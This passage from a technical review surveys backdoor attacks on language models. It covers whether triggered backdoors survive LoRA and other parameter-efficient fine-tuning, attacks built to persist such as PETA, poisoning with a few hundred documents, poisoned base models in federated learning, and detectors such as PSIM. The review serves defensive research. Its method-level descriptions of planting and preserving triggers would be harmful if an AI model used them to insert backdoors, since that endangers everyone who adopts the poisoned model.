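The main experiments used BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA 7B, all as text classifiers. The researchers poisoned each model by training all its weights on data that included 800 to 1,500 triggered examples. These examples came from the target class and kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would have revealed no errors. Before the clean fine-tuning, every backdoor had an ASR above 95%.

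The three types of trigger were a rare string ("mn"), a fixed sentence ("I watched this 3D movie"), and a grammatical structure. For the last type, the attacker rephrases the input to follow the structure, so no single word identifies the trigger.

The user then trained the poisoned model on clean data with full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8, a soft prompt at the input, the original P-tuning or P-tuning v2. The three prompt methods used only four or five vectors. The researchers did not report P-tuning v2 results for LLaMA.

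They also varied what the attacker knew. In one setting, the attacker had the user's exact dataset, which could happen if the user paid the attacker to train the model. In the other, more realistic setting, the attacker knew only the task and poisoned the model with a similar dataset. The user's dataset was SST-2, the film-review sentences that Kurita and colleagues also used, and the attacker's substitute was IMDB, another film-review dataset.

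### Film reviews, when the attacker knows only the task

The table gives the ASR after clean fine-tuning on SST-2, in percent.

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Soft prompt | P-tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.31 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 99.26 | 95.85 |
| BERT, structure | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 | 88.03 | 80.78 |
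| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 99.96 | 43.78 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 98.64 | 66.30 |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.45 | 71.10 | 80.60 | 72.71 | 66.41 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.19 | 70.85 | 95.05 | 87.02 | – |

Every PEFT method left a higher ASR than full fine-tuning in every row. The difference is largest for RoBERTa and LLaMA with word or sentence triggers. For RoBERTa with the rare-word trigger, full fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, while LoRA removed almost none. The user could not have detected this from clean accuracy, which was 95.4% with full fine-tuning and 95.7% with LoRA.

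In BERT, by contrast, the rare-word trigger still worked 77.63% of the time after full fine-tuning, and the sentence trigger 68.24%. The triggers worked even more often after LoRA fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning would still have left a user with a dangerous model.

The gap is also smaller with grammatical triggers. For RoBERTa, the ASR was 58.45% after full fine-tuning and 71.10% after LoRA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trigger's grammatical structure may also occur in the clean training data. If so, some clean examples pair the trigger with a correct label, and training on them would tend to weaken the backdoor directly.

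The study does not report the ASR of unpoisoned models, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining ASR comes from a backdoor. A clean RoBERTa model misclassifies about 5% of SST-2 reviews, so an ASR of 9.35% may be close to ordinary error. The ordinary error rate could be much higher for grammatical triggers, since rephrasing a review into an unusual structure can obscure its meaning. Part of the 58.45% may not come from the backdoor.

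### Other datasets and better-informed attackers

The researchers repeated the experiment on CR, a set of customer reviews, and CoLA, a set of sentences that the model judges as grammatically acceptable or not. The next table shows the average of their nine results (three models with three triggers each) for each dataset and setting.

| User's dataset | What the attacker has | ASR after full fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA | Difference |
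|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Similar dataset | 43.4 | 89.8 | 46.4 |
| CR | Similar dataset | 65.5 | 96.0 | 30.5 |
| CoLA | Substitute dataset | 79.2 | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| SST-2 | Exact dataset | 65.6 | 99.2 | 33.5 |
| CR | Exact dataset | 77.7 | 99.4 | 21.6 |
| CoLA | Exact dataset | 96.1 | 99.8 | 3.7 |

These averages cover 54 pairs of results. ASR was higher with LoRA in 43 pairs, tied in 10, and lower in one (BERT on CoLA with a grammatical trigger, at 16.45% compared with 23.99%). The direction of the effect is very consistent, but its size depends heavily on the dataset.

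On CoLA, full fine-tuning almost completely failed to remove backdoors with word and sentence triggers. The ASR of these triggers stayed above 98% for all three models, whatever the attacker knew. This is surprising because the attacker's substitute for CoLA was SST-2, so the user was fine-tuning every weight of a model trained on film-review sentiment for the rather different task of judging grammar.

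Knowing the exact dataset usually helped the attacker. With LLaMA and the sentence trigger on SST-2, the ASR after full fine-tuning was 99.67% when the attacker had the exact dataset and 14.19% otherwise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean training is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the user's data match the attacker's. A likely reason is that the poisoned model already fits those data, so clean training changes it little. For BERT with the rare-word trigger, however, the ASR was lower with the exact dataset (45.80%) than without it (77.63%).

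Results for other models were just as uneven under full fine-tuning. With the rare word as the trigger on SST-2, ASR after full fine-tuning was 32.78% for MPT 7B and 98.57% for Vicuna 7B. After LoRA fine-tuning, it was 100% for both. Even closely related models can differ widely. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations, but LLaMA kept only about a third of its ASR after full fine-tuning.

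Another test on BERT combined the word and sentence triggers in one model. Full fine-tuning left an ASR of 94.61%, well above the ASR for either trigger alone when the attacker knew only the task. On AG's News, a set of news articles in four categories, when the attacker had the exact dataset, full fine-tuning left an ASR of about 46% for the rare word, 48% for the sentence and 95% for the grammatical structure. LoRA left over 99% for all three.

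Full fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. Backdoors survive LoRA fine-tuning more consistently, at least when the trigger is a rare word or a fixed sentence.

### Is the number of parameters to blame?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the survival of backdoors to the small number of trainable parameters. Their main evidence is that the average attack success rate against RoBERTa on SST-2 was 58.83% after P-tuning v2, compared with 90.43% after the original P-tuning. The averages for BERT were closer, at 91.6% and 95.5%. When the attacker had the exact dataset, RoBERTa's sentence backdoor survived both methods almost intact.

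P-tuning v2 reduced the rare-word ASR to 43.78%, while LoRA left it at 99.74%. The number of trained parameters cannot explain P-tuning v2's larger reduction unless it also trained a large auxiliary network. In RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, P-tuning v2's five key vectors and five value vectors per layer contain 245,760 parameters. Rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices, a common choice, has 786,432.

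The researchers' tests of different settings also suggest that size is not the whole explanation. The ASR stayed stable when they increased the number of vectors in the original P-tuning or widened its auxiliary network. It varied more when they changed the learning rate for LoRA, and they conclude that the learning rate may be the only setting they tested with a pronounced effect.

The learning rates in the main comparison ranged from 0.00002 to 0.002, depending on the method, so some modules may have learned too little to disturb the backdoor. This is a concern for prompts on CoLA, where RoBERTa with a soft prompt had a clean accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 85.7% after full fine-tuning. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a model could score nearly as well by labeling every sentence acceptable.

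This is less of a concern for LoRA on SST-2, where clean accuracy was similar to that of full fine-tuning or better. But accuracy after training does not show how much the module had to learn. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned the same types of model with IMDB and tested them on SST-2 before any clean fine-tuning. With the rare-word backdoor, RoBERTa already scored 81% and BERT 76%, but LLaMA scored only 51%, about the same as guessing. If Zhao and colleagues' LLaMA started from a similar point, it learned nearly the whole task during LoRA fine-tuning, reaching 95.9% accuracy, and the ASR was still 100%.

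### Weak updates as an alternative explanation

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA preserves backdoors mainly because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. Low rank, in their view, is not the main cause. They analyse a classifier with a single frozen weight matrix, to which LoRA adds an update multiplied by a scale $s$ (normally $\alpha/r$). They prove that the correct label beats the attacker's target on a triggered input if $s$ is greater than

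$$s^{\star} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the frozen matrix and the update, which measure the most each can stretch an input. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the frozen matrix pushes a triggered input towards the target. $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ bounds how much the trigger can interfere with that effect. The result requires $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ to be larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$.

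Suppose the largest singular value of the frozen matrix is ten times that of the update, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.5, and $\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is 0.25. Then $s^{\star}$ is 20. The experiments on BERT and RoBERTa used $\alpha = 16$ and $r = 8$, so $s = \alpha/r = 2$. The update would have to be ten times as large to guarantee that the ordinary evidence outweighed the trigger.

The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a backdoor could also fail at a smaller scale. The proof requires an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption gives a lower limit. The proof works if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's exact strength.

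Luong and Chen's measurements fit the general idea. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of the LoRA updates were far below those of the frozen weights. They also enlarged a LoRA update after training it on poisoned LLaMA. The ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales, then fell sharply. At a scale of 128, clean accuracy dropped too, so simply enlarging an ordinary update is a poor remedy.

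The modified method, RoRA, keeps the low rank but randomly switches off part of the frozen weights' contribution during training, so that the module has to learn more of the task. It also discourages the update from aligning with the frozen matrix's directions. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers. Under RoRA, the ASR on SST-2 with the rare-word trigger was 7.5% for BERT, 6.5% for RoBERTa and 2.3% for LLaMA, so low rank evidently does not make these backdoors impossible to remove.

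RoRA was much less successful on CoLA with the sentence trigger, where the attack success rate (ASR) was still 60% in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa. Its results are also the best of several runs. For LLaMA on SST-2, halving the share of weights switched off raised the ASR from about 2% to 54%. A user who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble telling which setting had removed the backdoor.

Luong and Chen also tested three variants of LoRA. For BERT with the rare word on SST-2, the ASR was 43% with PiSSA, 56% with DoRA and 35% with OLoRA, all below the 78% that Zhao and colleagues reported for full fine-tuning. PiSSA and OLoRA start from directions taken from the pre-trained weights, so training can change part of what the attacker poisoned. This might explain their results but not DoRA's, since DoRA does not start that way. None of the three is a dependable fix, because all of them left an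 ASR above 90% for LLaMA on the same task.

These results help explain the effect but do not independently confirm it. Luong and Chen copied their figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA from Zhao and colleagues, and ran only the variants and RoRA themselves. The two sets of figures also come from models that different researchers poisoned.

### What the measurements do not cover

Zhao and colleagues tested only text classification, mostly of single sentences, with two to four possible answers. The models they used date from 2023 or earlier. LLaMA, Vicuna and MPT can generate text, but the researchers used them only to choose labels. They therefore did not test whether a backdoor that makes a model write harmful code, for example, would survive in the same way.

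The experiments also did not include federated training, where repeated averaging and differences between clients' data could change how much the module learns to counteract the trigger.

### Attacks designed to survive PEFT

The backdoors in Zhao and colleagues' study were fairly ordinary. An attacker who expects the user to freeze the base model can prepare for it. Hong and Wang (2023), in *PETA*, describe an attack that simulates the user's later training while the attacker is poisoning the base model. In outline, it solves

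$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta, \delta^{*}(\theta)\big), \qquad \delta^{*}(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{PEFT}}(\theta, \delta)$$

The base weights are $\theta$, and $\delta^{*}(\theta)$ is the module that clean training would produce on top of them. The attacker simulates this module and looks for base weights that keep a working backdoor and perform well on clean inputs when the module is attached. The attacker then discards the simulated module and publishes only the base model. The user attaches a new module and trains it on clean data.

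Hong and Wang tested PETA on RoBERTa-base, with modules that had 0.5% as many parameters as the model. The trigger was a biblical writing style. The table compares PETA's ASR, in percent, with that of a simpler attack that poisons the same base model without simulating the user's training. ASR was measured only on inputs outside the target class.

| User's module | Attack on the base model | Offensive posts | News articles |
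|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Without simulation | 81.58 | 99.60 |
| LoRA | PETA | 87.24 | 99.75 |
| Adapters | Without simulation | 84.65 | 99.77 |
| Adapters | PETA | 96.61 | 99.91 |

Simulating the user's training added 6 to 12 points to the ASR on offensive posts and almost nothing on news, where the simpler attack had already succeeded. The test set has only 859 posts, and only the offensive ones count towards the ASR, so the gains there come from fairly few posts.

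The attacker did not need to know which module the user would choose. When Hong and Wang simulated adapters and the user trained LoRA, the attack success rate on offensive posts was 96.28%, compared with 87.24% when they correctly simulated LoRA. This suggests that other differences between runs matter at least as much as guessing the right module.

PETA also worked when the attacker and the user had different datasets for the same task. With rare-word triggers, a base model poisoned on news articles reached an ASR of 100% after the user trained LoRA on Twitter posts. With the datasets swapped, the ASR was 98.79%. A standard rare-word attack reached 95.83% and 95.32% in the same tests, while an unpoisoned model gave the target label in 0.56% and 4.42% of cases.

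The standard attack's results are independent evidence that ordinary backdoors survive LoRA. They come from a smaller model and include the clean baseline that Zhao and colleagues omit. But Hong and Wang never fully fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data, so their experiments don't test whether backdoors survive PEFT better than they survive full fine-tuning.

*A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studies a different situation. As Hong and Wang explain, the attacker poisons the module and publishes it, and the user continues training that module on clean data. This training changes the parameters that contain the backdoor, so freezing the base model does not protect the backdoor. Gu, Fu and colleagues found that backdoors planted this way tend to fade. To counteract this, their attack controls the gradients during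 poisoning so that clean and poisoned examples conflict less.

A small module can therefore have opposite effects on a backdoor's survival, depending on whether the backdoor is in the frozen weights or in the module itself. A malicious client in a federated system usually plants its backdoor in the module, so Zhao and colleagues' measurements are a poor guide to how long such a backdoor will last.

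### Evidence from newer generative models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found neither an independent replication nor a direct refutation of Zhao and colleagues' comparison between full fine-tuning and PEFT on larger generative models. The evidence is also narrower than it looks from the number of citations. Luong and Chen cite three papers for the claim that LoRA retains backdoors, but two have the same lead author, Shuai Zhao. The third is Gu, Fu and colleagues' study of poisoned modules.

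Studies of newer models show that survival depends on the attack as well as on the fine-tuning method. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the ASR of a simple rare-word backdoor to 0% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and below 5% in Llama 3.2 1B. Backdoors from BadEdit, which edits a model's weights directly, persisted better in larger models but reached an ASR of only about 48 to 54%. The paper's own attack, which chooses the trigger so that clean training tends to reinforce the backdoor, was much more resilient. The paper mainly compares attacks, so these figures are not evidence for or against a difference between full fine-tuning and PEFT.

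Zhan and colleagues take a related approach with their software-engineering agents, but keep the trigger fixed. Before releasing a model that already has a backdoor, the attacker trains a LoRA adapter on it to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with whatever clean training the user does next.

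## When the shared base model is poisoned: spread and detection

A federation that starts from a poisoned base model gives the backdoor to every client at once. Averaging the clients' modules does not dilute it. There appears to be no published experiment on exactly this case, in which clients freeze a poisoned base model and train small modules on clean data. The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

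1. Every client starts from the same poisoned weights. This is true by design.
2. Clean training of a small module usually leaves the backdoor working. Zhao and colleagues measured this, but for a single user rather than a federation.
3. Averaging many clients' modules makes little difference. This is an inference.
4. Robust aggregation, meaning rules for combining updates that limit or remove outlying ones, does not help, because honest clients send honest updates. Researchers have tested this, but not with PEFT.

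The claim about averaging holds exactly in one simple case. Suppose that each client starts from the shared module $\delta_t$ and takes one gradient step over all its $n_k$ examples, with learning rate $\eta$. The server's weighted average is then

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\nabla L_k(\delta_t) = \delta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\delta_t)$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples, $L_k$ is client $k$'s average loss and $L$ is the average loss over everyone's examples. A single user who held all the data would take the same step, so the backdoor would survive equally well. Real clients take many steps between averages, so the two kinds of training differ, and nobody seems to have measured whether the backdoor then survives more or less often.

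*ShadowFPT* (2026), a study of federated prompt tuning for models that link images and text, notes that most defences examine what clients send, while the frozen model largely determines how the system represents its inputs. However, the paper's attack comes from malicious clients, not from a poisoned base model.

### A compromised foundation model on the server

Xi Li, Jiaqi Wang and their co-authors have written three papers on how a backdoor spreads from a compromised foundation model to a federation. In all three, the foundation model stays on the server and generates training data, with GPT-4 producing the text and DALL-E the images. The backdoor comes from hidden instructions in GPT-4's prompt, not from altered weights. These instructions add a trigger and a false label to a fifth of the synthetic examples outside the target class.

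The clients train every weight of either the small language model DistilBERT or the image classifier ResNet-18, and they never receive GPT-4. None of the three papers uses PEFT.

The backdoor reaches clients differently in each paper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, had the server train the shared model on 10,000 synthetic examples before the first round. Clients then trained it on clean data for 50 rounds of ordinary FedAvg. In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, the server also retrained the shared model on the synthetic data after every round. In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, clients had different network architectures, so the server could not average their weights. Instead, each client trained its own model on the synthetic data, and the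 clients then learned from one another's predictions on those data.

The researchers compared each attack with two baselines, training with no attack and training with a single malicious client. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for IID data. Each round included all clients in the 10-client runs and 10 or 15 clients in the 100-client runs.

| Study and dataset | Clients | No attack | One malicious client | Compromised foundation model |
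|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, film reviews (SST-2) | 100 | 22.3 | 65.8 | 99.8 |
| Same | 10 | 42.1 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Li and colleagues, news articles (AG-News) | 100 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 93.8 |
| Same | 10 | 0.7 | 98.9 | 95.6 |
| Li and colleagues, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 74.4 |
| *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 96.4 |
| Same | 10 | 2.0 | 40.6 | 93.8 |

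The compromised model has its clearest advantage over a single malicious client when there are 100 clients. The malicious client takes part in only some rounds, and many honest updates dilute its own. A backdoor in the starting model is in every client from the beginning, however many there are. With ten clients, the malicious client did just as well as the compromised model on text.

The film-review results look stronger than they are, because models without a backdoor already gave the target label for 22 to 42% of triggered reviews. The malicious client in Li and colleagues' study was also a fairly weak attacker, since it only poisoned its data and did not enlarge its update.

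The attack was less reliable when clients had different architectures. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of only 19.8% with five clients and non-IID news articles, compared with 41.9% for an attack by a malicious client. With 50 clients, five of them taking part in each round, the ASR was 72.2%, compared with 0.3% for the malicious client.

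### Do defences against malicious clients help?

Li and colleagues state that their attack evades existing defences, but did not test any. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* reports tests of seven defences. Six act when the server combines the updates, for instance by capping their size, adding noise or discarding suspicious ones. The seventh, pruning, takes place after training and uses clients' clean data to find and remove neurons that may carry the backdoor.

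On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and IID data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.8% without a defence. Capping the size of updates reduced it to 72.4%. Capping updates and adding noise reduced it to 80.2% and lowered accuracy by 15 points. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update scored as most reliable, left the ASR at 93.4%. Pruning was the most effective defence overall, but it only reduced the ASR to 84.8% in this setting. The lowest ASR in any of the tests was 37.8%, with pruning on news articles. With non-IID data, Krum lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 44 points and still left an ASR of 83.7%.

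These results fit the claim that filtering updates cannot stop a backdoor when every client is honest. But they could also have another explanation. The server retrained the model on poisoned data after each round, so the backdoor would have returned even if a defence had removed it during averaging.

In a more relevant test in the paper, the poisoned data affected only the starting model, and the later synthetic data were clean. The ASR was high at first, then fell to about 10% as the clients trained every weight on clean CIFAR-10 images. In Li and colleagues' study, the server also used poisoned data only before the first round, yet the backdoor mostly survived all 50 rounds. The two experiments differed in their triggers, number of clients and amount of local training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

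A backdoor in the starting model can therefore fade when clients update every weight. If the base model is frozen, the backdoor stays in its weights. Robust aggregation only handles the modules that clients train, so no rule for combining them can delete the backdoor. A rule could only change how well the combined module happens to counteract it.

### How plausible is a poisoned base model?

Few organisations can afford to train a foundation model, so most download one. Attackers usually exploit this by publishing either a poisoned dataset or a model that already has a backdoor, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025). Comparing a download with the developer's published checksum, a short code computed from the file, would expose an altered copy but not a backdoor that entered through the developer's own training data.

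Poisoning training data takes less material than researchers used to assume. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

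With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to poison. These results suggest that a tiny part can be enough, and Souly and colleagues point out that developers take much of the training text from the public web, which attackers can alter.

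The researchers did not show that such a backdoor would reach a federation intact. Developers train a model further before release, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives this training. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Continued training on clean text slowly reduced the ASR, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

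Making a model produce gibberish is also simpler than making it give a chosen wrong answer on a client's task. An attacker who poisons web text does not know which federations will use the model or what for, whereas Zhao and colleagues' attackers knew at least the task. Planting some backdoor in a base model therefore seems fairly easy, but much less is known about planting one that is useful against a particular federation. A malicious publisher who alters the weights directly has more control, but has to persuade whoever runs the server to choose that model.

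### Detecting triggered inputs

Zhao and colleagues designed a detector that makes use of the backdoor's tendency to survive. They call it the Poisoned Sample Identification Module, or PSIM. It works as follows:

1. The defender copies the clean training set and replaces every label with a random one.
2. The defender attaches a module to the poisoned base model and trains it on these examples.
3. When an input arrives, this detector classifies it and gives a confidence, the probability of its most likely label.
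4. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise an ordinary model, which the user has trained with the correct labels, classifies it.

Random labels make the detector unsure about clean inputs. With $K$ equally likely labels, its expected loss on any input is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability it gives to label $j$. This is lowest when every $p_j$ is $1/K$, so for a two-way choice the ideal confidence on clean inputs is 50%. The trigger never appears in the training data, so the model should still connect it strongly with the target.

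The earlier three-weight example shows the same effect. Its score was $v(w_cx_c + w_tx_t)$, with $v = 1$, $w_c = 1$ and $w_t = -10$. If the module can change only $w_c$, random labels push $w_c$ towards zero. A clean review then scores about 0, or 50% confidence, while a triggered review scores about −10, or 99.995% confidence.

The next table gives the ASR on SST-2, in percent, averaged over three models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA) and three triggers (a rare word, a fixed sentence and a grammatical structure).

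| User's training method | What the attacker has | Without PSIM | With PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Similar dataset | 43.4 | 7.3 |
| LoRA | Similar dataset | 89.8 | 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | Exact dataset | 65.6 | 10.4 |
| LoRA | Exact dataset | 99.2 | 13.7 |

With the PSIM detector, LoRA was only about three points worse than full fine-tuning, and much safer than full fine-tuning without PSIM. For LLaMA with the rare-word trigger, PSIM cut the attack success rate after LoRA from 100% to 0%, whether or not the attacker had the exact dataset.

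PSIM clearly failed in some cases that the averages don't show. With the grammatical trigger and the exact dataset, LLaMA's ASR with PSIM was still 50.6% after full fine-tuning and 55 to 56% after the PEFT methods. Ordinary sentences can share the trigger's structure, so random labels probably weaken the structure's connection to the target label. With fixed sentences as triggers, BERT's ASR with PSIM was still 38.2% after LoRA.

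PSIM also rejects some clean inputs. With LoRA, it lowered clean accuracy by about two points on average and by six at worst. Defences that rewrite the input did worse than PSIM on many triggers. In one test, LLaMA was fine-tuned with LoRA, the trigger was a sentence, and the attacker had only a similar dataset. The attack success rate was about 94% with ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence improbable, about 94% with translation into German and back, and 0% with PSIM.

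The best threshold is less settled. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 0.8 and got the best overall result at 0.7. They report that high thresholds hurt clean accuracy, which is odd, because a higher threshold should reject fewer clean inputs. The best value may change with the number of labels, since the ideal confidence on clean inputs is 25% with four labels. For a model that writes free text, it isn't obvious what the threshold should apply to.

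A fully fine-tuned model can also serve as the detector. In a test on BERT with the rare-word trigger, the researchers trained detectors in five ways to protect a model that the user had adapted with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned detector left the lowest ASR, 3.6%, compared with 7.9% for the original P-tuning, 15.4% for LoRA and 27.8% for P-tuning v2. In the three-weight illustration, training every weight on random labels would eventually shrink $v$ as well and erase the trigger's effect, but BERT's detector had evidently not reached that point. The researchers preferred P-tuning because it needed less memory and kept clean accuracy slightly higher.

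### Running the detector in a federation

Someone in the federation would have to train PSIM, and the clients would have to run it on each input, because they normally use the finished model on their own devices. Each accepted input then passes through the base model twice, once with the detector's module and once with the ordinary one. Both modules can share one copy of the frozen weights, so the extra storage is small.

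The server usually has no access to the clients' data, but it might be able to train the detector on unlabelled public text of the same kind, because PSIM discards the true labels. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. If the public text differed too much from the clients' inputs, the detector might stay confident about ordinary inputs and reject them.

Clients could instead train the detector together, using the same rounds of averaging as for the main module. If both modules were rank-8 LoRA for Llama 2 7B, a client's module traffic over 100 rounds would double from 1.7 to 3.4 GB, still much less than the 13.5 GB download of the base model. But a malicious client could then tamper with the detector too.

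Local training avoids that risk and adds no traffic, though a client with few examples may train a poor detector. Skewed labels should matter less than usual because the labels are random, but skewed inputs could still matter. For example, a hospital with records from only one department might get a detector that remains confident about other departments' records.

The server cannot use the detector to check in advance whether the base model is safe, no matter who trains the detector. The detector responds only when a triggered input arrives, and the defender has none to test it with. Using clean data, the defender can measure how many ordinary inputs a threshold would reject, but not how many attacks it would miss.

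### Cleaning the base model before distribution

A server could try to remove the backdoor by training every weight of the base model on clean data before sending the model to clients. For Llama 2 7B, the weights, gradients and two running averages per weight take up 54 GB at two bytes per number, not counting activations. That is too much memory for a phone, but the server only has to do this training once, and the clients' download stays the same size.

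The nearest evidence on how well this would work is discouraging. In Zhao and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning, the backdoor often survived. The clients would then freeze whatever remained of the backdoor. The server might also have only public data that differ from the clients' data, although this could help if the public data also differ from the attacker's.

Full fine-tuning and detection can work together. For BERT with the rare-word trigger, when the attacker had only a similar dataset, full fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 77.6%, and adding detection with PSIM reduced it to 4.7%. The combination takes more resources, and it did not solve the problem of grammatical triggers in LLaMA.

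Other methods try to neutralise the backdoor during module training, so that clients don't need a detector afterwards. One is RoRA, Luong and Chen's variant of LoRA. *Obliviate* (2024) presents another, for task-agnostic backdoors, which an attacker plants without knowing the user's task. In the paper's comparison on one such backdoor, BadPre, PSIM did far worse than Obliviate. PSIM depends on a fixed connection between the trigger and a task label, so this result would make sense if BadPre's trigger had none. However, the comparison comes from Obliviate's own developers, and neither PSIM nor Obliviate has an established record in federated training.

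Clients might also continue training after the federation ends. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server planted a backdoor in a shared question-answering model, and a few steps of clean training on a client's own data gradually suppressed it. The trigger was a meaning rather than a rare word, which the paper suggests is why ordinary clean data could weaken the backdoor. A rare-word backdoor in a frozen base model would probably be harder to remove this way.

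The inputs that PSIM rejects could help remove the backdoor, because some of them would contain the trigger, which the clean training data lack. Clients could check these inputs by hand, label them correctly, and add them to the training data for the ordinary module. This would work only after an attacker had used the backdoor, and only for triggers that the detector catches.

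## Backdoors inserted by malicious clients through low-rank updates

When the base model is clean, a malicious client has to train its backdoor into the same small module that honest clients use. In the main federated experiment on how LoRA affects such backdoors, Vuillod and colleagues found that a very low rank slowed insertion. But a backdoor that had time to become established lasted longer after the attacker left than one inserted under full fine-tuning.

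### A vision model with five malicious clients

Vuillod and colleagues used a vision transformer with 85.9 million weights. Their main task was to classify the 27,000 satellite images in EuroSAT into ten classes of land use. They simulated 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each round. They trained for 1,500 rounds because they had in mind systems that keep learning from new data, such as phone keyboards.

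Five of the 100 clients were malicious. A quarter of their images carried the trigger and a false label, which came to about 1.25% of all the training images. The server selected malicious and honest clients in the same way, so a round included 0.5 malicious clients on average, and more than half of the rounds included none. The malicious clients left after a set number of rounds, called the attack window, and the honest clients continued training.

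The researchers compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 2, 8 and 32 on the query and value matrices. At rank 2, clients trained only 81,400 parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. Of these, 73,728 were in the low-rank matrices, and the rest matches the size of a ten-class classifier. The researchers initialized LoRA from the strongest directions of the pre-trained weights (the PiSSA method), but LoRA's standard initialization led to the same conclusions.

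In the baseline attack, the trigger was a small red square in the corner of the image. The researchers also tested three attacks from earlier work. Neurotoxin is designed to keep the backdoor out of the parameters that honest training changes most. DBA divides the trigger among several attackers, and A3FL adapts the trigger to the shared model during training. Clean accuracy was about 97% with or without an attack, at every rank.

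### Low rank slows insertion

The table shows how many rounds the model needed to reach 95% clean accuracy without an attack, and how many it needed to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% under each attack.

| Measure | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no attack | 6 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| ASR, baseline attack | 29 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| ASR, Neurotoxin | 30 | 31 | 34 | 52 |
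| ASR, DBA | 33 | 35 | 31 | 51 |
| ASR, A3FL | 26 | 18 | 26 | 28 |

Nearly all the delay occurred at rank 2. At ranks 8 and 32, Neurotoxin, DBA and the baseline attack took about as long as they did under full fine-tuning.

An attacker with more computing time, malicious clients or poisoned data can also avoid most of the delay at rank 2. A3FL needed only 28 rounds, although it took over 20 times as much computing time as the other attacks. The baseline attack needed 31 rounds with ten malicious clients instead of five, and 33 rounds when five clients poisoned all their images.

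The model learned the ordinary task before it learned the backdoor. In the baseline attack, the ASR did not start to rise until about round 15, even though the attackers took part from the beginning. By then, clean accuracy had passed 95% at every rank. A federation that stops training once the model is good enough might finish before the model learns the backdoor, but a system that trains continuously cannot avoid the backdoor this way.

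### Persistence depends on the length of the attack

With an attack window of 30 rounds, lower ranks appeared to make the backdoor both less effective when the attackers left and quicker to fade afterward. When the attackers left, the baseline attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. With A3FL, the ASR stayed above 60% for 400 rounds at rank 32 but for only 90 rounds at rank 8. Full fine-tuning did not fit this pattern, and its results varied widely between attacks.

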